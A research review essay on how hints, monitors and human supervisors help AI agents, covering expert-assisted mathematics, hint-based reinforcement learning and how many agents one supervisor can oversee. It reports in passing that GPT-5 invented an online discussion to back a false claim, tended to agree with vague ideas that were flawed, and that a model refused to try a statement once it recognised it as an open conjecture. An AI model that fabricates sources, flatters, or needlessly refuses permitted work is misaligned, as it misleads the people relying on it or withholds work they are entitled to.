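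Training on outcomes takes many replays, and VoS needs them for each combination of agent, task and method. It also needs the model's word probabilities, which limited the study to models the researchers could run themselves. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler evidence for a monitor that stops failing runs instead of sending hints. The monitor learns readable rules from past trajectories. A rule might fire when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. A running score rises when a rule fires and falls when none does, and the monitor stops the run once the score is high enough. On coding tasks, it saved 34% of the tokens but stopped 14% of the runs that should have continued. A supervisor could use similar rules to decide which trajectories to read.

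### Human observers may differ

The advisers in these steering experiments were models, and human observers may behave differently. People step in later than models do and seem to have other reasons for stepping in. In Teo and colleagues' brain teasers, live human advisers interrupted 37% of the attempts that were going to succeed, and models interrupted 72%. With hindsight, the models left these attempts alone, but people still interrupted 40% of them. A third of people's messages in these cases praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a flawed step in reaching it.

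In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people complete 400 web tasks with an agent they could interrupt. People stepped in to correct mistakes and break loops, but also when they saw the agent heading for something they didn't want. Someone who had asked for toothpaste might mention a brand only after seeing the agent's choice. A monitor that predicts errors would miss interventions like this. Some people stepped in rarely and late, then finished the task themselves, while others stepped in earlier and handed control back.

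People may not agree on which steps call for help. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the same instructions and asked them to mark where someone should interrupt a coding agent. They marked 8, 6 and 15 of its 56 actions, but there was no action that all three marked. The agent fixed the bug without any of the proposed interruptions. This was a single trajectory, so it is weak evidence of how often observers disagree.

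## Hints from experts in mathematics and scientific research

In most of the experiments so far, advisers helped with tests someone else had set. Researchers who use a model on their own problems can draw on more knowledge, and some have published their conversations. These records show what the expert typed and what the model did next, but seldom what the model would have done without the hint, because a researcher who already has a proof has little reason to run the conversation again.

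### An easier problem first

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest cases. The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca had recently worked out the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole, meaning the transformations that turn one solution into another, and asked GPT-5 Pro to find them. After five minutes, the model wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones.

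Lupsasca opened a new conversation and asked the same question about a much simpler equation, for flat space with no black hole. The model got this right in about ten minutes. When Lupsasca then repeated the original question word for word, the model worked for 18 minutes and found all three symmetries it had missed.

The warm-up question contained no method or part of the solution. The model solved the easy case itself and then had its own answer to build on, much as Gick and Holyoak's participants had the story of the general. But Lupsasca already knew the answer, and someone who didn't might not have realised that flat space was the right place to start. The model also made only one attempt without the warm-up, which was much shorter than the successful one, and a second attempt might have worked too.

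### Half an idea from the expert

In other cases the expert and the model each supplied part of an idea. One of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, number 848, asks how large a set of numbers between 1 and *N* can be if, for any members *a* and *b*, *ab* + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime. Erdős asked whether the largest such set consists of the numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25, which make up 4% of the total. A simple argument, already posted online, showed that no such set could exceed about 10.5% of the total.

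Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a hunch, based on another mathematician's online comment, that the existing argument probably counted some numbers more than once and that a "stability-style analysis" might correct for this. After 21 minutes on this conceptual hint, the model proposed that a single member outside the expected groups would severely restrict all the others. A set with such a member could contain at most about 5.5% of the numbers. Bubeck and colleagues call this idea a key step "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". The model made many errors when it tried to go further, and people completed the proof.

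Christian Coester, a computer scientist, gave GPT-5 different amounts of help on several related tasks. The tasks concern a player who must stay inside a region that keeps changing, without knowing how it will change next. The goal is to prove a minimum for how much further the player must travel, in the worst case, than someone who knew the changes in advance. A higher minimum is a stronger result.

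| Task | What Coester supplied | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Test a natural strategy for the player | The question | Showed that the strategy can fail badly, with small errors that Coester fixed |
| Raise the proven minimum of 1.5358 in two dimensions | A suggestion to move the region continuously | Proved only the known minimum again |
| The same | A concrete plan with one technical gap | Closed the gap, which gave π/2, or about 1.571 |
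| Extend the result to any number of dimensions | The plan, and a request to generalise it | Raised the known minimum by about 11%, with errors that were easy to fix |

The general suggestion failed and the concrete plan worked, but part of that plan may have come from the model. During one of the failed attempts, its visible reasoning included the idea of aiming for π/2, a number Coester had not considered.

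The last row also suggests that giving too much direction can be harmful. Coester had been trying to reach higher dimensions by solving the three-dimensional case first, but left this out of the prompt. The model split the space into two-dimensional parts and applied the plan to each. Coester suspects that concentrating on three dimensions had made it harder to see this simpler route. Telling the model to start with three dimensions might have caused it to miss the route too.

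### When the expert's job is to say no

Sometimes the expert contributes no idea and only rejects a bad argument. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain error-correcting code needs if it is built on a network of *n* points. An easy argument shows that *n* checks are enough. GPT-5 kept answering that *n* checks are also necessary and gave a series of faulty proofs. At one point it made up an online discussion in which one of the two researchers was told that *n* checks are necessary.

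One of the faulty proofs contained the beginning of a good idea. When the two researchers challenged it, the model produced a correct and elegant proof that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers later showed, without the model, that *n*/2 is exactly right.

The experts had not thought much about the question beforehand, so they could not have given the answer away. They only had to recognise that each argument was wrong, which an adviser without privileged information can also do in a field they know well.

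Their check of the logic also missed that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same result, with the same proof, nearly three years earlier. Once the researchers knew about the paper, they asked GPT-5 Pro about the problem in a fresh conversation, and it found the source.

A second case concerns an open problem from 2012 about whether a hidden property of a growing network can be recovered from one late snapshot. A version of GPT-5 with added software for mathematical research chose what to measure and outlined a proof by itself, but skipped some details. When the researchers asked ordinary GPT-5 to fill these in, it made several false starts. In one, it cited a theorem to prove that a quantity shrinks to zero, but the theorem shows only that the quantity settles at some value. After "some human pushback" it found a correct but needlessly complicated argument, and the researchers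 wrote a simpler one.

The same system also proved an inequality about tree-shaped networks that had been open for about a decade. The researchers gave it no mathematical hints, but they first asked it to prove a related, known inequality, then showed it that proof when they asked for the open one. They also discarded a few incorrect proofs. Neither looks like a hint in the transcript, but starting with the known inequality resembles Lupsasca's warm-up, and discarding incorrect proofs is the same work that Guruswami and Gopalan did.

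Software can do some of this rejecting. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind. One part of it writes a solution, another looks for mistakes and a third revises, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. An expert who has to read every proof would rather receive none than a wrong one, and Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia's ability to report failure made their collaborations more efficient.

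The model can also find flaws in the expert's ideas. When the mathematician Timothy Gowers was looking for networks that seem random but are not, GPT-5 Pro found the flaw in one proposal after another within seconds. It was less dependable when his ideas were sketchier, tending to reply that they worked and to fill in details that proved wrong on a close reading.

### Help that contains no mathematics

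Some useful interventions have nothing to do with the content of the problem. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) reports that when the researchers attached a research paper, the model sometimes recognised the statement to be proved as an open conjecture and refused to try. When they removed the paper and gave the model only the statement and the definitions, it usually attempted the proof.

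In another case, the paper was nearly all the help the model got. The researchers attached it and asked the model to find and solve an open question in it, with their standard instruction to be rigorous. The model picked a conjecture about assigning items to people as the items arrive, and disproved it with an example of three items and two people. The researchers checked the arithmetic. Attaching a paper can therefore stop one attempt and start another, so an adviser may have to try both with and without it.

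Long projects with many agents need a different kind of non-technical help. In *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape*, Konrad counted the messages in a May 2026 project where a lead agent directed teams of agents that programmed problems from machine-learning papers. Konrad typed 40 messages while the lead agent took 1,026 turns. Konrad classified eight of these messages as changing the direction of the work, about one for every 128 turns. Roughly ten only asked how things were going.

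The most important messages were about procedure. The lead agent was creating a separate public branch of the code for every small piece, and would have ended up with 72. Its own audits had not caught this because they checked the quality of the code, not how the agents were organising it. The agent stopped within seven minutes of an angry message from Konrad and did not go back to the practice. The count of eight is probably too high, since it includes the message that set the project's goal.

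### Grading the human contribution

As models do more of the work, it becomes harder to tell from a finished paper how much help they had. Feng and colleagues propose grading each result twice, once for how much the AI contributed and once for how much the result matters. This is how they grade their own work:

| Significance | Mostly human | Collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
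| Negligible novelty | | | Three Erdős problems |
| Minor novelty | | | One Erdős problem |
| Publishable research | Two papers | Two papers | One paper |
| Major advance | | | |
| Landmark breakthrough | | | |

They also publish their prompts and the model's outputs, and suggest attaching a "human-AI interaction card" to each result to document who did what.

In the one paper labeled autonomous, the label covers the mathematical solution but not the choice of problem or the writing. The paper calculates eigenweights, numbers that three mathematicians had needed in earlier work but could determine only in some cases. Aletheia found the general answer without human intervention, using methods from a field those mathematicians did not know well. But the problem came from their research, and they knew the general case was worth trying because they had seen an earlier model solve a special case.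 People also wrote the final paper, as they did for all the results, because Feng and colleagues hold that only humans can be accountable for what a paper contains.

Other scales define their levels differently, so the same project could get quite different grades on two scales. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels, from research done entirely by people to research done entirely by AI, and places much current work at or below a level where AI carries out the research but people decide whether to accept it. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), even the most autonomous level includes occasional human corrections, and the researcher starts with a plan and a list of approaches that have already failed.

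None of these scales measures the size of a hint. Work graded as a "collaboration" might have needed one question from the expert or fifty pages of partial proofs. The published transcripts are more useful than the grades for judging how much help a model needs.

### From conversations to single prompts

The GPT-5 case studies contain an early sign that the need for help was falling fast. The first version of a paper on optimisation proved a guarantee for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* describes how sharply the slope of a function can change. The second version raised this limit to 1.75/*L*, the best possible value. GPT-5 Pro reached 1.5/*L* when given only the first version and a request to improve it. OpenAI's internal models, which could think for hours, reached 1.75/*L* without seeing the paper. A stronger model made up for a smaller hint, as in the hinted scaling laws.

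In February 2026, Woodruff and colleagues wrote that "rarely does a model solve a deep open problem in a single shot". Eight months later, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups of related results and that the model had been given about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a result typically took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

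If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. The other 3,600 or so would be well suited to measuring how much hints help. An expert could give one conceptual hint for each problem in a random half, while the model retried the other half without a hint.

Less is known about human input to the most famous result. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that Alpöge contributed more at earlier stages, but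 it doesn't show whether he contributed ideas, corrections or the choice of a route.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe a "heated dispute" over how much people and AI had each contributed to an earlier proof, OpenAI's September solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An interaction card would have helped in both cases.

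### Successes, failures and the choice of problem

Published conversations make hints look more effective than they are. Woodruff and colleagues set out to document successful collaborations, and a hint that didn't help rarely becomes a case study. Nobody counted the hints that didn't work, but Bubeck and colleagues do report some failures. The system that proved the tree inequality had first failed on a few Erdős problems, and Coester's later attempts to raise the minimum again did not succeed.

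Knowing how many problems a model tried helps, but these counts also need care. Aletheia's developers ran it on 700 Erdős problems listed as open and reported 13 as addressed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate. In eight of the 13 cases, the system had found an existing solution in the literature, and only five solutions seemed to be new. Nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were really open, and one turned out to be nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 contest for Chinese students.

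A fixed set of new problems avoids much of this. In the second round of a project called First Proof, four AI systems attempted ten research problems they could not have seen before. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) reports that solutions to seven of the ten received at least one passing grade from an expert. People still had to choose problems that were neither trivial nor hopeless and state them precisely, which is easy to overlook because it happens before the first prompt. Coester's request to "prove or disprove" a specific claim gave no hint about the method, but it had already turned a vague curiosity into an answerable question.

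### Which expert inputs are still needed

For the kind of problem that the October model solved, experts mostly no longer need to supply warm-ups, plans or line-by-line corrections. No one seems to have repeated Lupsasca's test on a current model, so we can't be certain that one could now solve the same black hole problem from a single question. Hints may also still be useful on harder problems. *MechMath Agent Team* (July 2026) describes a system designed on the assumption that its agents will sometimes reach a deadlock they can't resolve. When this happens, the system writes a readable report for a mathematician, who can annotate it or give an instruction, and the agents resume from where they stopped.

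Experts are also becoming less necessary for checking proofs, at least those written in Lean. McBurnett reports that the community that maintains Lean certified the Riemann proof within a day, although nobody had read it through. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

Most research has no such checker. When Woodruff and colleagues had a model review a cryptography paper, it found a fatal gap between a definition and the construction meant to satisfy it. The model also raised less relevant objections, and two outside cryptographers had to confirm which one mattered.

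Explaining a result may now take more expert time than finding it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett, wants the profession to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it.

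## Training an agent so that it does not need the same hint twice

The simplest way to make a hint last is to add it to the agent's instructions for every later task.

*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such notes help an agent running on the model Llama-3.1-70B. The agent worked on tasks from ToolQA, a set of questions whose answers are in databases of flights, businesses or research papers, and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving email, calendars and spreadsheets. With only a description of its tools, it completed 66.1% of the ToolQA tasks and 17.2% of the OfficeBench tasks. Notes with advice and examples for each type of task raised these figures to 96.9% and 89.1%.

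An agent that has to handle every type of task needs all the notes in its prompt, and including them all lowered success to 88.4% and 81.3%. The agent also reread the notes at each step, so it read about 75,000 tokens per ToolQA task. A system could look up only the relevant notes, but it would have to predict which ones a step will need.

### Coaching with hints

Alakuijala and colleagues moved the hints out of the prompt and into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They used two copies of the model, a teacher that sees the hints and a student that works without them.

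1. The teacher works through the training tasks with the hints in view.
2. The student sees the same tasks and earlier steps, usually without the hints. Training shifts the probabilities it gives to each next token towards the teacher's.
3. The trained student attempts the tasks alone. A person reads some of the failures, describes each kind of mistake and writes a short corrective hint for it.
4. A language model finds the steps where the student made that mistake. A new teacher, copied from the trained student, gets the hint at those steps and writes better actions.
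5. The student learns to take the better actions without the hint, and the process repeats from step 3.

Suppose the Minecraft teacher has read the hint that stone lies beneath the soil and gives "dig" a probability of 90%, while the student, without the hint, gives it 20%. Training raises the student's probability until it digs without being told. In a real example, the agent had to list the institutions behind a research paper and named some twice. The corrective hint was "Remember to remove duplicate institutions."

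| Agent | Hints in the prompt | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Only the relevant ones | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Llama | All | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | All | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Llama after one round of training | None | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama after two rounds | None | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Llama after three rounds | None | 97.9% | 90.3% |

The second and third rounds took only 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. The trained agent read 5,564 tokens per ToolQA task, about a thirteenth as many as before. Some of what it learned also carried over to new types of question, on which it scored 86.4% in a separate test, compared with 74.7% for the untrained model with all the notes.

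The method took more work than writing a few hints. People also wrote the first set of notes and the descriptions of each mistake, and the benchmarks supplied the correct answers used to identify failed runs. The method also requires a model whose weights the supervisor can train. A note takes effect immediately, and anyone can read it or delete it if it turns out to be wrong. So it makes sense to start with a note and train only on hints that have proved useful many times.

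In later methods, the model does more of the coaching. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), the model uses feedback such as failed tests to locate its own error and write the corrective hint. For tasks with many steps, *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) recommends hints that explain the error but focus on the decision at that step. An error message may reveal too little, while a full successful run gives the teacher information about later actions that the student did not have.

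### Why reinforcement learning stalls

Coaching needs a teacher that can succeed once it has the hint. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, but it stalls on problems the model never solves. In a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

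advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If all the attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Here is a group of eight attempts before and after a hint that leads to two successes.

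| | Rewards | Average | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hint | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no successes | 0 |
| After the hint | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how often a group is useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is

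1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ − *p*⁸

This is about 8% when *p* is 1%, 90% when *p* is 25%, and 99% when *p* is 50%. It falls back to 8% when *p* is 99%, because there is also nothing to compare when every attempt in a group succeeds. The best hint for training therefore brings the model's success rate close to one half. Ueno and Miyazawa aimed for the same rate with human students in their programming tutor.

Weak models waste many problems this way. When Liao and colleagues trained a small Llama model without hints, it never solved 40.2% of its training problems. Hints reduced this to 30.0%. For a stronger Qwen model, the share was only 1.3% even without hints.

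### Releasing the hint a little at a time

In Liao and colleagues' method, the model sees a reference solution during training and writes its own hints at three levels, without revealing the final answer. One problem is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97.

| Level | Hint, in outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite both numbers in terms of *b*, and turn the question into one about a simple expression |
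| 2 | If *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, it also divides any combination of the two in which *b* cancels out |
| 3 | Subtract 9(*b* + 7) from 9*b* + 7 to leave a constant, then list its divisors |

The constant is −56, so *b* + 7 must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, and the answer is 70.

The model first tries each problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, it gets up to three levels of hint, in order, until an attempt succeeds. It gets no hints at test time. On six sets of maths problems, this training raised the average accuracy of three small models by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points over GRPO, although training one of them took 2.3 times as long.

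Hints worked better when the model kept rewriting them as it improved. On very hard problems with second-level hints, accuracy reached 58.3% with hints the model rewrote during training, 56.5% with hints from the much stronger GPT-5, and 55.4% with hints the model had written before training. A hint that suited the model at the start may be too easy or irrelevant a few hundred training steps later.

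In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used the opening of the reference solution as the hint. They took 595 problems that a Qwen model had failed 64 times in a row and showed the model the first 20% of each solution, then 40%, and so on up to the whole solution, until at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Training with these openings raised average accuracy on three sets of maths problems to 31.7%, compared with 27.8% for GRPO without hints. The comparison favours hints because the researchers chose problems from which plain GRPO could learn almost nothing.

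Adjusting the amount of help during training didn't always improve results. Choosing the length of each opening once, before training, gave 31.7%, while choosing it again at every step gave 30.8%. With written hints, however, adjusting them during training gave higher single-attempt accuracy on all five test sets than keeping them fixed.

### Learning to depend on the hint

A model trained with hints may just get better at using hints. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Teach to Learn* that this can cancel out the benefit. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it without hints on nine sets of maths problems. After GRPO training without hints, accuracy was 47.58%. It was only 44.96% when hinted attempts kept the same weight throughout training, but 53.76% when that weight faded as the model began to solve problems alone.

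Agrawal and colleagues give less credit for successes that depended on the hint. They multiply each attempt's advantage by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 25%, a success counts on average for 1/25 of its usual weight. A failure counts for 1.32 times as much as usual (0.99/0.75), because the model failed despite having help. In practice, they apply the correction to each token and limit its size. Without the correction, training eventually collapsed.

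Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second model to write hints that are easier to do without. They define a successful solution's hint reliance as

log(probability of the solution with the hint) − log(probability without it)

If ρ is the average reliance on the hint over successful solutions, the success rate without the hint is at least the hinted success rate times e^−ρ. If ρ is log 10, for example, the model would succeed without the hint at least a tenth as often as with it. The hint "Try factoring the left-hand side" should produce low reliance, since the model might have thought of it, while a hint that writes out the factors should produce high reliance because it does the factoring for the model.

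When Xia and colleagues penalised reliance on hints, the hints became shorter and contained less algebra. For one geometry problem, the hint shrank from 108 words that set up the equations to 18 words that suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The short hint led to success in 13% of attempts, compared with 38% for the long one. But across six sets of maths problems, models trained with the penalty scored higher when tested without hints, by 0.9 points for a Llama model and 1.5 for a Qwen model. This is another example of the assistance dilemma, because the hint that helps most with the current problem may teach the model less for later ones.

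A short hint can still give too much away. Another published example has only 27 words, but it gives the length the model needs as "just above 25", and the correct answer is 25.

*SPROUT* (2026) reports that coding agents often recite a user's hint in later steps or quote test names from it. Training then removes the hint, so the agent learns from steps that refer to a message it can't see. *SPROUT* avoids this by writing the guidance as one of the agent's own turns, with brief reasoning followed by real tool calls.

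### Critiques and corrected actions

An expert who reviews an agent's mistakes can record what the agent should have done or explain what was wrong. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as training data. Four student models worked on customer service tasks and shopped in a simulated online store. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every step and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each mistake. In most versions, the training data kept the mistake and added a message saying the step was wrong. The student then learned to produce the critique, the corrected action or both. At test time it worked alone, with no critiques.

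The averages below cover all eight combinations of student and type of task.

| What the student learned from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.8% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake removed | 51.2% |
| The mistake, then the corrected action | 52.5% |
| The mistake, then the critique | 57.4% |
| The mistake, then both | 59.5% |

Students trained only on critiques beat those trained only on corrected actions in all eight combinations, even though they never saw the right action for the steps they had got wrong. The size of the gain is less certain, because much of it comes from one small model in the online store. Without that case, the full method's lead over plain corrected actions shrinks from 8.4 points to 5.6.

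Copying the expert's complete runs was riskier. It worked fairly well in customer service, but in the online store it cut the three smaller students' success rates to between 15% and 19%, below their starting rates. They had learned to keep searching as the expert did, but not when to stop and buy something.

These results differ from those for live help, where telling a model how to fix an error worked better than telling it what was wrong. A corrected action solves the current problem, but the same situation may never come up again. The reason the original action was wrong, such as a refund rule the agent overlooked, is more likely to apply to the next task.

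Zeng and colleagues also tested what the expert needs in order to write useful critiques. In the main experiment, it had detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake and privileged information about each customer service task, including the correct actions, the customer's hidden situation and the grading criteria. The researchers then removed the instructions, the privileged information, or both.

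| What the expert had | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions and privileged information | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Minimal instructions and privileged information | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Minimal instructions only | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |

Removing the privileged information lowered the students' success by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Replacing the detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered it by 2.7 points, and the weakest student accounted for most of that drop.

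The expert didn't have to be a better model than the student, either. When Gemma 4 31B trained on critiques of its own work, written with access to the privileged information, its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in the store. Similarly, Dai and colleagues found that in live code repair, the same adviser was far more useful when it could see the solution.

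Expert knowledge therefore seems most useful for specifying what a correct result looks like on a particular task. A supervisor with a spare hour may help more by writing down the requirements and correct outcomes for a set of failed tasks than by polishing a reviewer's instructions, since a model can turn that information into critiques. The supervisor may not need to score the work too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model learning to judge work like an expert grader learned as much from the grader's written comments alone as from comments with scores.

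The privileged information in Zeng and colleagues' experiment was close to an answer key. A company can write one for refunds and flight changes, but a scientist supervising open research can't, so the critiques would have to depend on the scientist's judgement of which approaches look promising.

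## How many agents one supervisor can help, and what that means for oversight

Notes and training can remove the hints that agents keep needing, but each new block still takes someone's time. The number of agents one person can keep working depends on how long an agent can go without help and how long the help takes. Researchers who studied people controlling several robots at once, including Olsen, Goodrich and Crandall, expressed this as

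fan-out = time an agent works unattended / time per intervention + 1

If a robot can run alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, its operator can help five other robots while it runs, which makes the fan-out six.

### Sixteen Minecraft agents, in theory

The timings Wang and colleagues report for their Minecraft system are enough to calculate fan-out, which they didn't estimate themselves. With the larger questioning model, hard tasks took an average of 1,265.6 seconds, including 79.4 seconds of the expert's time. The agent worked alone for the other 1,186.2 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about 16 agents per expert (1,186.2 / 79.4 + 1). When experts had to read the agent's raw log instead, the same calculation gives about 5.

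| What the expert received | Fan-out on medium tasks | Fan-out on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The raw log | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Questions from the smaller model | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Questions from the larger model | 13.3 | 15.9 |

If the average timings include failed runs, each additional success on hard tasks took about 110 seconds of an expert's time with the larger model's questions and about 535 seconds with raw logs.

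A supervisor can raise the fan-out by ignoring the agents, so a high fan-out doesn't mean they are doing well. On the stone pickaxe task, raising the limit from one failure to three increases the fan-out from about 3 to 10. An even higher limit would increase it further, but the agent would complete the task less often. Fan-outs are only comparable when the agents succeed about equally often.

### Waiting in line

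Sixteen is an upper limit because the formula assumes that each agent gets stuck only when the supervisor is free. Real agents sometimes get stuck at the same time, and then all but one have to wait.

A standard queueing model gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose each agent works for a random time averaging 1,186 seconds, then needs help for a random time averaging 79 seconds, and the expert answers requests in the order they arrive. If both times follow an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in such models, the results are:

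| Agents | Share of time the expert is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 17 seconds |
| 8 | 48% | 51 seconds |
| 12 | 69% | 110 seconds |
| 16 | 86% | 216 seconds |
| 20 | 96% | 396 seconds |

With 16 agents, each one waits more than three and a half minutes for help that takes 79 seconds. Going from 16 agents to 20 lets the expert answer only 11% more requests per hour but nearly doubles the wait. Waiting may be harmless in a game that pauses, but it matters more if the agent is repairing a live website.

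Requests may also come in bunches, because agents that start similar tasks together may reach the same obstacle at the same time. An expert who notices this can answer them all with one message. The simulations in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* showed that the order of the answers matters too.

### Rebuilding the context

A supervisor who turns to a different agent has to remember what that agent is doing and why. If this adds one minute to every intervention, the fan-out of 16 drops to between 9 and 10, while the fan-out of 5 drops only to about 4. Switching reduces fan-out most when the help itself is short, so it takes away much of the benefit of well-framed questions.

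Wang and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea of how long it can take to rebuild context. On hard tasks, experts took 231 seconds longer when they had to work out the problem from the raw log, though they may have spent some of that time writing fuller advice. The experts apparently helped one agent at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of switching between agents.

Supervisors also get tired. In *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025) asked people to guide several models through a long writing task and found that fatigue often made the collaboration less efficient. An editor that showed the models' proposals side by side reduced the mental load compared with the original text-only terminal, but the researchers didn't measure by how much.

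Few people seem to supervise close to 16 agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that in the first half of 2026, more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The rest may not have reached the limit of their attention, since many people don't have three suitable tasks to hand over.

### Whether longer tasks need longer interventions

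Better agents should be able to work alone for longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks a related quantity called the time horizon, which it last updated in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. If unattended working time grew as fast and interventions stayed the same length, one expert could go from supervising 16 Minecraft agents to about 150 in a year.

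There are good reasons to doubt that forecast. A horizon of a working week describes the difficulty of a task, and the agent may take much more or less than a week to do it. The agent also fails at half of such tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon of a 40-hour working week could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

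Each doubling of an AI's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

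The largest doubt is whether METR's time horizons hold for real work. The author and investor Ramez Naam compared METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of agents. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, as Faisal reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the estimates based on METR's chart at 41 and 33 times as high, or about six and nine hours. If we treat OpenAI's two figures as unattended working time and allow two minutes per intervention, the fan-out is 9 using the shorter figure and more than 260 using the longer one. A supervisor should therefore measure how long agents last on the actual work before deciding how many to run.

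Even within one company, an average success rate can mislead because agents do much better on some kinds of task than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained model). A supervisor might therefore be able to handle ten agents checking training runs, for example, but struggle with three writing inference code.

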